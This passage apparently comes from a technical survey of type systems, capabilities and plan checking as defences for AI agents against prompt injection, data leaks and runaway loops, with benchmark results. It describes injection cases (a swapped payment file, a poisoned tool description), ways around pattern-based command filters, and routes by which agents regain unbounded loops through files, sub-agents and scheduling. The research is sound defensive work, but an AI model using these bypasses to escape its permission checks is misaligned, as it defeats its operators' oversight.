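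The benchmark has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. Three models ran each of the 144 combinations three times, and Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same combination. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan applied `endorse` to the file's contents, so the label check let the payment through. Without `endorse`, the check blocks this attack but also blocks the legitimate payment.

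The table gives the share of tasks completed, compared with CaMeL with its security checks on and off.

| Tasks completed | GPT-5.2, no attack | GPT-5.2, attacked | MiMo-v2.5, no attack | MiMo-v2.5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38% | 30% | 38% | 42% |

With 16 tasks, the figures without attacks are uncertain by about 20 to 25 percentage points either way. Under attack, Randori clearly completed more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on. With MiMo-v2.5, its completion rate was about 13 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL with its checks off. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CaMeL, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules and lets the model make exceptions. When Garby and colleagues removed `endorse`, Randori's score without attacks fell from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5,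 and from 75% to 63% with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

The security result is limited evidence for the labels because few of the attacks in this benchmark can succeed against an agent that plans first, with or without labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs tool calls that a plan for the user's task would not contain, so writing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop it. Even with CaMeL's checks off, attacks succeeded in only five of the 622 attacked runs that finished. The theorem is stronger evidence, but it applies only if developers label data sources correctly and put the right checks in the tools.

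### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Two papers apply the halting problem to AI safety as a whole and reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can reliably prevent a superintelligent AI from harming people. Its proof has the same form as the one for the two-line email program, with any harmful act in place of the email.

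The proof is correct. The conclusion about containing an AI depends on four premises:

1. The controller must block a program if it would do harm, and only then.
2. The controller must be right about every program and every input.
3. The AI can simulate any program, so its language is Turing-complete.
4. The language includes an operation that harms people.

The argument depends mainly on the words "and only then" in premise 1. If the controller may also block harmless programs, it can be as simple as a rule that rejects every program containing a harmful operation. Many designs lie between perfect prediction and complete isolation, which Alfonseca and colleagues object would forfeit the benefits of the AI. One such design is a checker that accepts only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that, at best, some small error rate must remain,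 but if harm has a precise definition, a checker can err only by rejecting harmless programs, as type checkers do.

Premise 4 matters more than premise 3. A Python program in a sandbox without network access can simulate any computation but cannot send an email. The AI's programs are dangerous because they combine unrestricted computation with a harmful operation, and a designer can restrict either one.

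Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted languages because they expect problems such as epidemics and climate change to require Turing-complete ones. They give no proof, and Turner's argument about running time counts against this view, since any function that can't be written in System T would take too long to compute on some inputs anyway.

The proof concerns one program with one known input. If the AI's language were total, a controller could settle that case by simulating the program until it stops, so the proof would no longer work as it stands. The simulation would have to predict how the world responds, which is hard for other reasons. If the controller had to approve a program in advance for every possible input, the question would be undecidable again, as `report` shows.

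### The argument that halting makes alignment decidable

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. They propose building AI systems that always halt, and argue that for such systems the question becomes decidable. Their argument has three premises:

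1. A computable judge function takes an input and an output, and returns True if the output is acceptable.
2. The AI halts on every input.
3. Every input has the same fixed length of L bits.

There are then 2ᴸ possible inputs. A checker can run the AI on each of them, apply the judge to each output, and declare the AI aligned if every output passes. Melo and colleagues then claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, but they don't repeat the third premise.

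That wider claim is false. The program `report` always halts, yet no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs are harmless for every n. Transformer encoders, neural networks that read a text and classify it, are another counterexample. An encoder computes each answer in polynomial time, but *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that, for a common mathematical model of these networks, no algorithm can decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. The question becomes decidable if the texts have a maximum length, or if the network calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real networks do. Even then, a checker may need exponential time or more.

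The procedure therefore depends mainly on the fixed input length, which makes the number of inputs finite. It also requires halting, because otherwise the checker could run forever on the first input. With both premises the procedure works, but only in principle. An 80-bit input is about ten characters of text, and checking all 2⁸⁰ such inputs at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. A typical prompt is far longer. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking every input is intractable.

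Their more practical proposal is a filter that applies the judge to each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default that the judge accepts. No one has to check all the inputs in advance. Halting ensures that the user eventually receives an answer, but the filter is safe without it, because a model that runs forever never produces an output.

The filter is only as reliable as the judge, so the argument depends mostly on its first premise. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written a computable function that recognizes every unacceptable output, and they call defining it the main practical difficulty. For an agent, the judge would also have to recognize harm that results from many actions, each acceptable on its own. Melo and colleagues state explicitly that halting does not guarantee alignment.

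They also suggest two ways to make an agent halt. A step budget forces it into a final state, whatever it is trying to do. Alternatively, a growing time penalty can be subtracted from the agent's reward, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any reward it could gain. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it works only if the agent really pursues the reward its designers specified, and whether an AI does that is the question they set out to make decidable.

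## Types that limit what an agent's program may touch

Meijer's email assistant caused harm with one function call, so a ban on recursion would not have stopped it, but a rule limiting who may receive mail would have. Type systems can enforce such rules even in languages where programs may run forever. Two agent systems from 2026 use types this way: ELBA, whose agents write Haskell, and TACIT, whose agents write Scala. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it uses an operation that its type does not allow.

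Recursion causes no trouble for such a checker, because the checker does not have to follow the program's calls. Suppose that programs of type `Mail ()` return nothing and may send mail only to colleagues, and that an agent writes this one:

```
nag :: Mail ()
nag = do { remind manager; nag }
```

The checker examines the body once, confirming that `remind manager` has an acceptable type and assuming the declared type of `nag` for the inner call. The function passes. It sends reminders forever, and each one goes to a colleague. This reasoning is sound for safety properties, because a violation would have to happen at some step and the checker has approved every step. It would not work for termination, because the proof would have to assume that `nag` stops.

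### An effect type with three operations

In Haskell, a program's type also describes its effects, meaning anything it does beyond computing a value. A program of type `Int` only computes a whole number, while one of type `IO Int` may also read files or contact servers. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a public calculator in which a model writes a program of type `Int` for each request. A visitor could ask it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial. Even if the model complied, the type checker would reject the program, because a program that deletes files has an `IO` type.

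`IO` allows every effect, so a developer who wants to permit only a few defines a narrower type. The main example that Zhou and colleagues built with ELBA, their Haskell library, is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer introduces an effect type `BibIO` with only three operations, given here in simplified form:

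```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The symbol `::` means "has type", and a DOI is a publication's permanent identifier. The agent may write any program of type `BibIO ()`. If a user wants the oldest paper on a topic, this one passes:

```
do dois <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bibs <- mapM dblpFetchBib dois
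   appendToBibFile (head (sortOn year bibs))
```

It searches DBLP, fetches the record for each result, sorts the records by year and appends the first one to the file. Sorting has no effects, so the agent can use it freely. The checker rejects the following program, which writes an invented entry straight to the file:

```
writeFile "refs.bib" "@article{smith1998, title = {A Paper Nobody Wrote}}"
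```

The standard function `writeFile` returns a program of type `IO ()`, and the agent has no function that turns an `IO` program into a `BibIO` program.

The agent could also try to pass an invented record to `appendToBibFile`, but that operation accepts only a `Trusted Bib`. The library hides the constructor, the function that builds such values, so an agent's program can get one only by calling `dblpFetchBib`. The effect type is still needed, because without it the agent could bypass the library and call `writeFile`.

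A developer could enforce the same rule without types by giving the agent one tool that both fetches a record and appends it. But then the model would have to read the records one by one to find the oldest, instead of sorting them with a line of code.

Programs of type `BibIO ()` can still run forever. This one passes the checker and queries DBLP until something outside the program stops it:

```
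let again = do { dblpSearch "privacy"; again }  in  again
```

Zhou and colleagues mention termination as a guarantee that richer types could add in future.

They tested the bibliography agent on 100 requests for citations on computer science topics, and counted a citation as invented if its authors, year or DOI were wrong. The ELBA agent invented none of its 925 citations. A conventional agent with a web search tool, running the same model, invented 19 of 1,002 and used about 65 times as many input tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the types, because only the ELBA agent could fetch records directly from DBLP. The single fetch-and-append tool would presumably have prevented invented citations too.

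### Permissions as values

A second ELBA library controls access to files through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable value whose possession is the permission to use a resource. Here the capabilities are values of type `Path`. The developer gives the agent's program one of them, `root`, which stands for a folder, and the operator `//` derives narrower ones from it:

```
readRIO (root // "notes.txt")        passes the type checker and runs
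readRIO "/etc/passwd"                fails the type checker: text is not a Path
readRIO (root // "../payroll.txt")   passes the type checker, fails when it runs
```

The type checker doesn't work out where a file name leads, so it accepts the third program. When that program runs, `//` resolves the name, follows any links and rejects any location outside the folder. The types ensure that a program can reach files only through `//`, so this check applies to every file access.

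Many coding agents instead compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways around such rules. A permitted command can start another interpreter, for example to run a line of Python that opens a forbidden file, and the patterns don't cover what that code does. The matching can also fail. After a faulty update in March 2026, Claude Code checked only the first of several commands joined by `&&` against its list of forbidden ones.

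Capabilities can also be used without a typed language. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a design for coding agents in which the harness holds all the capabilities and never gives one to the model. Each capability pairs an effect, such as writing, with a condition on the arguments, such as that the file is inside the project folder. Before every tool call, the harness looks for a capability that covers the call. This suits agents that call tools one at a time. However, if the tenth call breaks a rule, the first nine have already taken effect, whereas a type checker can reject a program before its first call.

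### ELBA under simulated worst-case attacks

To defend against prompt injection, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO tracks labels much as LLMbda does, but keeps one label for everything the running program has read so far. Once the program reads a web page, this label marks the program as no more trusted than the page. If the program then tries to write somewhere that requires more trust, LIO stops it with an error. As with file names, this check happens at run time. The type checker ensures that the agent's program acts only through LIO's operations, so that it cannot avoid the checks.

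An agent can keep its permissions by having a separate model call read the data in isolation, much like a fork in LLMbda, and return a sealed result. The main program keeps its label as long as it doesn't open the result. It can still pass a sealed message to the tool `sendDM`, which checks the recipient and the message before sending.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the part of AgentDojo set in a simulated Slack workspace, which combines 21 tasks with five attacks. The benchmark's ordinary attacks were too weak to be informative, since all four models resisted all 105 combinations even without ELBA's policies. But OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, produces stronger attacks that consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, so the researchers simulated the worst case. Whenever a call to the model received data containing an attack, they removed the rest of the prompt, leaving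 the attacker's text as the model's only instruction. They ran each combination seven times, for 735 runs per model and setting.

| Out of 735 runs | Attacks resisted, policies on | Attacks resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
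| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

LIO's rules should produce a perfect score, so this result mainly confirms that the developers implemented them correctly. The score also depends on the researchers' judgment about 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies, which AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found no security violation.

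The same model completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks with the policies than without them. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of restricting recursion, because the agents wrote Haskell with full recursion in both settings. Only the operations for using Slack differed, with ordinary `IO` types in one setting and LIO's types in the other. The policy itself forbids some legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to read a web page and then write to a person named there, the agent has to act on untrusted data, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. Zhou and colleagues suggest using strict policies to let harmless actions go ahead automatically, so that a person has to approve only the rest.

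The models had little trouble with Haskell's type checker. When a program fails the check, ELBA sends the error message back to the model, which tries again before any tool has run. Across the tests with no attacks and those with AgentDojo's ordinary attacks, this happened an average of 0.13 times per run and took 3.4% of the running time. In seven of 2,688 runs, the model used up its retries without producing a well-typed program.

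### Capture checking in TACIT

A secret can also leak through a program that uses only permitted operations. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential contract and to write to a public folder, but not to copy the contract into the folder. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capture checking to prevent such leaks. Capture checking is an experimental feature of Scala 3 that records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use.

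In their system, TACIT, a program that reads a confidential file receives its contents in a sealed container of type `Classified[String]`. The program can't open the container, but it can use the operation `map` to apply a function to the contents, and the result comes back sealed. In the following example, `f` is a file that the program may write to:

```
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")

secret.map(s => s.length)      accepted: the function has type String -> Int
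secret.map(s => f.write(s))    rejected: the function has type String ->{f} Unit
```

The plain arrow in `String -> Int` means the function uses no capabilities, so it can't write files or send anything. The arrow `->{f}` means the function may use `f`. Since `map` accepts only functions with a plain arrow, the compiler rejects the second line.

Capture checking also limits how long a permission lasts. An agent gets access to a folder by calling `requestFileSystem` with a block of code, and the access ends with the block. It might try to keep the permission by returning a function that reads a file later:

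```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
```

The returned function's type would have to mention `fs`, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects this program too. *LACUNA* (2026) uses tracked capabilities in a similar way to give an agent different permissions in each phase of a task.

TACIT treats the agent's model as untrusted, because it usually runs on another company's servers. If the agent prints a sealed value, the user sees the contents on a separate channel, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. To summarize a confidential report, the agent's program passes it to a second, trusted model, which returns a sealed summary.

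Odersky and colleagues tested whether an agent would leak secrets from a sample software project whose files included passwords and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected attacks, and added 11 requests in which the user openly asked for secrets or impersonated someone entitled to them. The table gives the number of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

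| Trials without a leak | Sealed secrets | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injected attacks | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injected attacks | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

When secrets were in plain text, whether they leaked depended on how well each model's developer had trained it to refuse. Sealing the secrets removed that dependence, because the compiler rejected the leaking programs regardless of the model's training. Sealing didn't reduce success on ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of them with sealed secrets and 83.3% with plain text, and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% and 88.3%, respectively. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup exaggerates Sonnet's improvement, because with plain text the model often ran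 out of time or paused to warn the user about an attack.

They also measured whether typed Scala makes agents worse at everyday work. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with single tool calls. On 300 software repair tasks, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools. It is hard to tell what the types contributed, because writing a program instead of making single calls often helps by itself. A comparison with untyped programs would have been more informative. The models coped with the unfamiliar notation. In the customer service tests, at most 8% of their programs needed correcting after a compiler error, usually just once.

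### CaMeL and the Python it leaves out

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection with a smaller language and checks at run time. It divides the work between two models, following a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted data and extracts information from it, but it can't call tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give this example of a plan:

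```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second line calls the quarantined model. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the messages. But the attacker can post a false address for Bob. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that inspects the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would stop this plan at its last line, even if nobody had tampered with the address.

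CaMeL's interpreter leaves out much of Python. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it excludes arbitrary `while` loops and uncontrolled `break` statements. Odersky and colleagues add that agents can't define their own functions, so they can't write recursive ones. A total language has to exclude most of these constructs too, although CaMeL's purpose is to track data. Leaving them out doesn't by itself prove that every plan stops, because in ordinary Python even a `for` loop runs forever if it keeps adding items to the list it is looping over.

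Odersky and colleagues explain why types make such restrictions unnecessary. If CaMeL's language allowed recursive functions and functions as arguments, checking a plan before it ran would require working out which function each call might reach and what data that function might carry along. This analysis can take exponential time. Capture checking avoids it because each function's type already lists the capabilities it uses, so the compiler can check one function at a time.

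Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on the same 21 Slack tasks, here without attacks:

| Tasks completed out of 21 | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, ELBA completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL. The difference is clearer under AgentDojo's direct attacks, where ELBA completed 43 to 52 of 105 and CaMeL completed 23 to 30. Part of this advantage may come from differences in the policies the two systems enforce. ELBA also took about three times as long, mostly because it calls the model again to respond to what it reads, while CaMeL writes its plan once.

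In the two columns without policies, CaMeL's agents, which had neither `while` loops nor recursion, completed almost as many tasks as ELBA's agents, which had all of Haskell. Under attack, CaMeL without policies fell behind with three of the four models (with Claude Opus 4.7, for example, 69 against 88 out of 105), but this could equally be because its planner can't read any data. The missing constructs therefore seem to make little difference on these tasks. This is weak evidence about other kinds of work, since reading and sending messages rarely calls for an unbounded search.

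TACIT's comparison with CaMeL is less favourable to types. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on all four parts of AgentDojo with two models and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks, while CaMeL completed 81% and 69%, though Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable. TACIT did much better in one case, travel planning with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it completed 64% of the tasks and CaMeL 1%. Both systems blocked nearly every attack. One of the 1,926 attacks on TACIT counted as successful. The attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in a hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the policy allowed.

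### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL evaluates its policies one call at a time, so much of a plan may run before a policy stops it. Meijer wants a separate program to verify the whole plan before any of it runs. If an agent plans before it reads any emails, an email can't add a step to the plan, but harmful instructions can reach the model earlier. In one of Meijer's examples, the description of the tool for fetching mail includes a claim that compliance rules require sending a copy of every summary to an outside address. The model reads tool descriptions before it plans, so it may include that step.

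Meijer's rule against sending fetched mail to outside addresses prohibits this step. Standard code analysis tools can search the plan for such a data flow, and if they find one, the plan never starts. Meijer didn't measure how planning in this format affects agents' success.

Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of this kind to CaMeL and called the resulting system CaMeLoT. In one of their examples, an agent investigates security alerts and may disconnect a computer from the network only after a human has approved it. With CaMeL alone, an agent that did not request approval could go through a long investigation before the final call failed. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite diagram of states and steps, and a standard verification program checks every path through it. If some path disconnects the computer without approval, the model receives that path as a counterexample and repairs the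 plan before any tool runs.

The check always gives an answer because the diagram is finite, even if the plan contains loops. CaMeLoT keeps the diagram finite by ignoring how many times a loop really runs, so the diagram allows both another round and an exit after every round. It therefore includes every path the plan could take and some it never would. These extra paths cause CaMeLoT to reject some harmless plans. In return, it can check rules about the whole course of a plan, including liveness properties such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on".

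Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are not available until the plan runs. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to express, and it leaves the others to CaMeL. In another test, it caught all seven plans that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules they expected CaMeL to miss.

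Other designers make the plan language small enough to check. *SPA* (2026) allows steps for reading, branching, repeating and acting, but no arbitrary computation in conditions or tool arguments, so that a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. *Soteria* (2026) describes a plan that its checker rejects. The plan cancels a flight reservation after looking at the booking's age, the cabin class and the insurance, but it never confirms that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip, which the airline's rules also require.

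Verifying everything in advance doesn't suit tasks where the data determines the next step, such as carrying out the requests in a colleague's email. Pact, a typed plan language presented in June 2026, checks each part of a plan as the model produces it. In Pact, questions to a person, tool calls and the model's own reasoning are all expressions with types. The model can also produce new types, further plans and rules for later steps. Pact checks each of these against the surrounding program and has a way to repair those that fail. Its developers report that this cut output tokens to just over a third and roughly halved the running time, compared with programs that test the model's output with ordinary assertions.

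### Harm that the checker accepts

A well-typed program can still do the wrong thing. ELBA's bibliography agent could fill a file with real papers on the wrong topic, and an agent with permission to write in a folder could overwrite everything in it. Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT does not aim to catch a model's reasoning mistakes.

Ruling out more of these errors requires more precise rules, and precise rules are easy to get wrong. Meijer gives the example of a user who wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. An obvious rule is that neither file may exist after the plan has run. The model could satisfy this rule with one short step that deletes `*.txt`, which would remove every text file in the folder. The rule must also require that all other files remain unchanged. In the Slack experiments, by contrast, strict rules blocked legitimate tasks.

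Somebody also has to write the typed interfaces. TACIT needed about 1,000 lines of Scala that all agents can share, plus a few hundred for each of the two customer service domains. If an interface lets agents start other programs, the types can't restrict what those programs do, because they run outside the checked language. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend permitting only specific commands and adding a conventional sandbox.

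TACIT's types also don't cover leaks through running time. A function that uses no capabilities could still reveal something about a password by how long it runs, much as the earlier program revealed a balance by printing one tick per dollar and then hanging.

All these guarantees depend on the compiler and the libraries. Haskell has a function, `unsafePerformIO`, that gives a program with effects the type of one without any. ELBA can exclude it by restricting agents to Safe Haskell, a version of the language without such loopholes. TACIT compiles agents' programs in a safe mode that forbids similar tricks in Scala, but library authors can exempt their own code from the restrictions and must then ensure its safety themselves. Researchers have published computer-checked proofs for the type system underlying capture checking, but they have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole prevents the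 leaks it is meant to prevent.

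## The loop around the program: repeated model calls, tools and sub-agents

An agent can run forever even if every program it writes stops. Suppose a customer asks an agent to report when a refund has arrived, and the agent must write its programs in a total language. It writes one line:

```
print(refund_status(4471))
```

The program prints "pending" and ends. The model reads the result and writes the same line again. If the bank has lost the refund, the agent keeps checking until someone intervenes. None of its programs contains a loop, but the harness does:

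```
history = [task]
while True:
    program = model(history)
    if program is None: break
    history.append(run(program))
```

A total action language guarantees that `run` returns, provided that the tools do. It has no effect on `while True`.

### How recursion comes back

The harness loop can restore everything the total language excluded. One step of any computation is easy to write in a total language, because it only turns the current state into the next one. An agent that saves the state in a file and runs one step per program can therefore carry out any computation, even one that never ends. For example, the search for a free Saturday becomes unlimited again if the agent writes a new program for each month.

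Tools are another way back. A tool `run_python` that takes text and returns text has a perfectly simple type, so the checker accepts `run_python("while True: pass")`. Leaving out Python doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent can write files, and can also run a file as a program in its own total language:

```
write_file("next", 'run_file("next")')
run_file("next")
```

Suppose a file contains a single call to `run_file`, which runs the same file again. The harness can type-check the file before every run, and the file will pass each time, but the loop never ends. This is Landin's knot, which creates recursion through a mutable memory cell, with a file in place of the cell. The file's type doesn't reveal the loop because it describes only text, which `run_file` executes as a program. By the diagonal argument, a total language, in which every program terminates, cannot contain a tool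 that runs all of the language's own programs.

Sub-agents make the file unnecessary. If an agent can call `ask_agent(task)` and its sub-agent has the same tool, the sub-agent can pass the task to another sub-agent, and so on.

A program can also arrange for work to happen after it has finished:

```
print(refund_status(4471))
schedule("tomorrow 09:00", "check the refund again")
```

This takes a second to run, and tomorrow's run will schedule the one after it. Sometimes the environment triggers the next run instead. If an agent that answers every email writes to a company whose agent does the same, each reply triggers another, even though neither agent has a loop or a scheduling tool.

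With `run_file` and `ask_agent`, the first program never finishes because it is waiting for a tool that never returns, which violates an assumption of the termination theorem. In the refund and email cases, the theorem's assumptions hold and every program finishes, but the theorem does not limit the number of programs.

According to *Token Budgets*, a retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt can cost thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The paper's 63 incidents, drawn from 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026, come from public bug reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

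### A calculus with a limited agent loop

One response is to move the loop into the language, where a theorem can cover it. Qin Liu does this in *λ_A* (2026), which extends the simply typed lambda calculus with model calls, tool calls, memory, random choice and a loop `fix_n` limited to n rounds. In simplified form, the loop works like this:

```
Typing:    if  e : (A → A) → (A → A),  then  fix_n e : A → A

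Running:   fix_0 e v      →  v
           fix_(n+1) e v  →  e (fix_n e) v
```

The term e describes one round of work. It receives the rest of the loop as an argument, usually named s, and calls s if it wants another round. Here is an agent that may search up to 20 times:

```
fix_20 (λs. λx. case (ask x) of
                   search  →  s (search x)
                   done    →  x)
```

The model reads the history x and chooses whether to search or finish. If it searches, the tool adds its results to the history and the loop continues. If it finishes, the loop returns the history. Liu translates agent configurations from five common frameworks into terms of this kind.

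The termination theorem says that every such loop stops if the model and the tools always return. The reason is that a limited loop is shorthand for a term without any loop:

```
fix_3 e   behaves like   e (e (e (λx. x)))
```

The longer term has a simple type, so Tait's theorem applies to it if model calls and tools are treated as built-in operations that always return a value of the right type. Liu takes this assumption as an axiom in a computer-checked proof, and acknowledges that real services may violate it through timeouts and rate limits. A harness can make the assumption true by returning an error message as the result whenever a call takes too long. The memory must also be restricted, because a memory that could hold arbitrary functions would allow Landin's knot.

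The abstract of one version of the paper describes the computer-checked proof as full, with 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, while the abstract of another describes it as partial, with 1,567 lines and 43 completed proofs. The argument that the loop terminates doesn't depend on which is right, because the translation into loop-free terms is short enough to check by hand.

The limit does affect what the agent returns. When the rounds run out, `fix_0` returns its input unchanged, so an unfinished history has the same type as a finished one, and the caller can't tell from the type whether the agent reached an answer. McBride's search avoids this by returning a separate "no" when the petrol runs out.

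### Twenty rounds or a million

Liu also derives a limit on cost: a loop `fix_n` costs at most n times as much as its most expensive round. That assumes the loop unfolds at most n times. The search agent does satisfy this, because each of its rounds calls s at most once. But the typing rule does not require it, and accepts this body for every type A:

```
λs. λx. s (s x)
```

Each unfolding now starts two loops, both with a limit one lower. If U(n) is the number of unfoldings, then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2 × U(n − 1), which gives 2ⁿ − 1:

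| Limit n | Unfoldings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

The body is the twice-function again, and the growth has the same cause as in the term n 2, which computes 2ⁿ. To make it expensive, let every round call the model:

```
fix_20 (λs. λx. s (s (ask x)))
```

At one cent and two seconds per call, the cost theorem implies a bill of at most 20 cents, but the program would actually cost over 10,000 dollars and take about 24 days. It would still stop, so it doesn't contradict the termination theorem. A program can run up such costs without `fix_n`, since `2 2 2 2 2 ask` has a simple type and would call the model 2^65,536 times.

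Liu compared the predicted maximum number of calls with the actual number for five agents, and none exceeded the maximum. A recursive factorial of 5 made exactly the six calls allowed, and a research agent with a limit of 20 rounds made 15 of its 40 allowed calls. These agents run ordinary loops in which each round leads to at most one more, so they could not have exposed the problem.

One repair is to give s an affine type, which requires every path through the body to use s at most once. Then U(n) is at most 1 + U(n − 1), so the loop unfolds at most n times and the cost theorem holds for its rounds. The search agent still passes, because a `case` runs only one of its branches. But the check would also reject a sensible agent that splits a report into three chapters and calls itself on each.

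The other fix is to let the loop branch and calculate how many calls it can make, using a checker like the one in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*. That paper's theorems cover only a calculus without recursion, but a loop with a fixed n is shorthand for a term without recursion. The checker should therefore be able to report a bound of about a million calls for the example above, and to reject the program if the budget is 20 calls.

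### Stopping rules in real configurations

Liu also built a tool that checks agent configurations, the files that specify an agent's model, prompt and tools. The tool translates each file into λ_A and looks for defects such as a loop with no stopping condition. It reported at least one error in 786 (94.1%) of 835 configurations from GitHub.

This figure is weak evidence of how many agents are broken, because many frameworks let developers put part of the configuration in Python code, which the tool didn't read. Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand, leaving out the framework CrewAI, whose tools are always defined in code. In 23 of the 50 cases, the Python code supplied the missing setting, so only 54% of the reports were correct. An extended version that also reads the Python code removed 22 of the 23 false alarms, raising the share of correct reports to 96%. It made no false reports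 on a larger sample of 175, but Liu judged the CrewAI files in that sample from knowledge of the framework instead of inspecting each one.

The results on termination are more useful. The tool's first rule reported every configuration that gave the agent no explicit way to finish, and Liu estimates that about 82% of those reports were false. Frameworks turned out to have six other ways of stopping an agent, such as a maximum number of rounds or a search for a particular phrase in the model's output. After Liu taught the tool about these, the estimated rate of false alarms fell below 5%, and the 483 reports split up as follows:

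| What stops the agent | Configurations |
|---|---|
| The framework's own code | 300 |
| Only a maximum number of rounds | 95 |
| Nothing that the tool could find | 88 |

About one configuration in ten therefore has no visible stopping rule. Most of the others in the table rely on framework code to terminate, and restricting the language of the agent's programs would not affect that code.

### Typed holes that the model fills while the program runs

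λ_A fixes the shape of the loop before the agent starts. *LACUNA* leaves it to the model. It adds one function to Scala:

```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

A call to `agent` is a typed hole, a gap in a program that code of a known type T has to fill. When execution reaches the hole, the model receives the task, the type and the surrounding source code, and writes Scala to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had written it there, with access to the same variables. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

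The model's code may contain further holes, and this replaces the harness loop. Asked for the year in which a bridge opened, the model might first write:

```
val hits = search("Sydney Harbour Bridge opening")
agent[Int]("Find the year the bridge opened")
```

The search runs, and then execution reaches the new hole. `hits` is now available to the model, which can either search again or write `1932`. Sub-agents, parallel work and the choice between a cheap and an expensive model become ordinary Scala code in the same way.

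The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller expects a number. The compiler rejects all of it, so the balance stays at 100. An interpreter that finds errors only as it reaches them would already have changed the balance. This protection covers only one hole at a time, so if the model can't fill a later hole, the code before it has already run.

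When the compiler checks code that contains a hole, it has to take the type of the hole on trust, just as it trusted the declared type of `nag` in the earlier example of the endless reminders. As before, this is sound for rules about what a program may touch, because the compiler checks the hole's contents before they run, but not for termination. The model can fill a hole of type Int with this:

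```
agent[Int]("Find the year the bridge opened")
```

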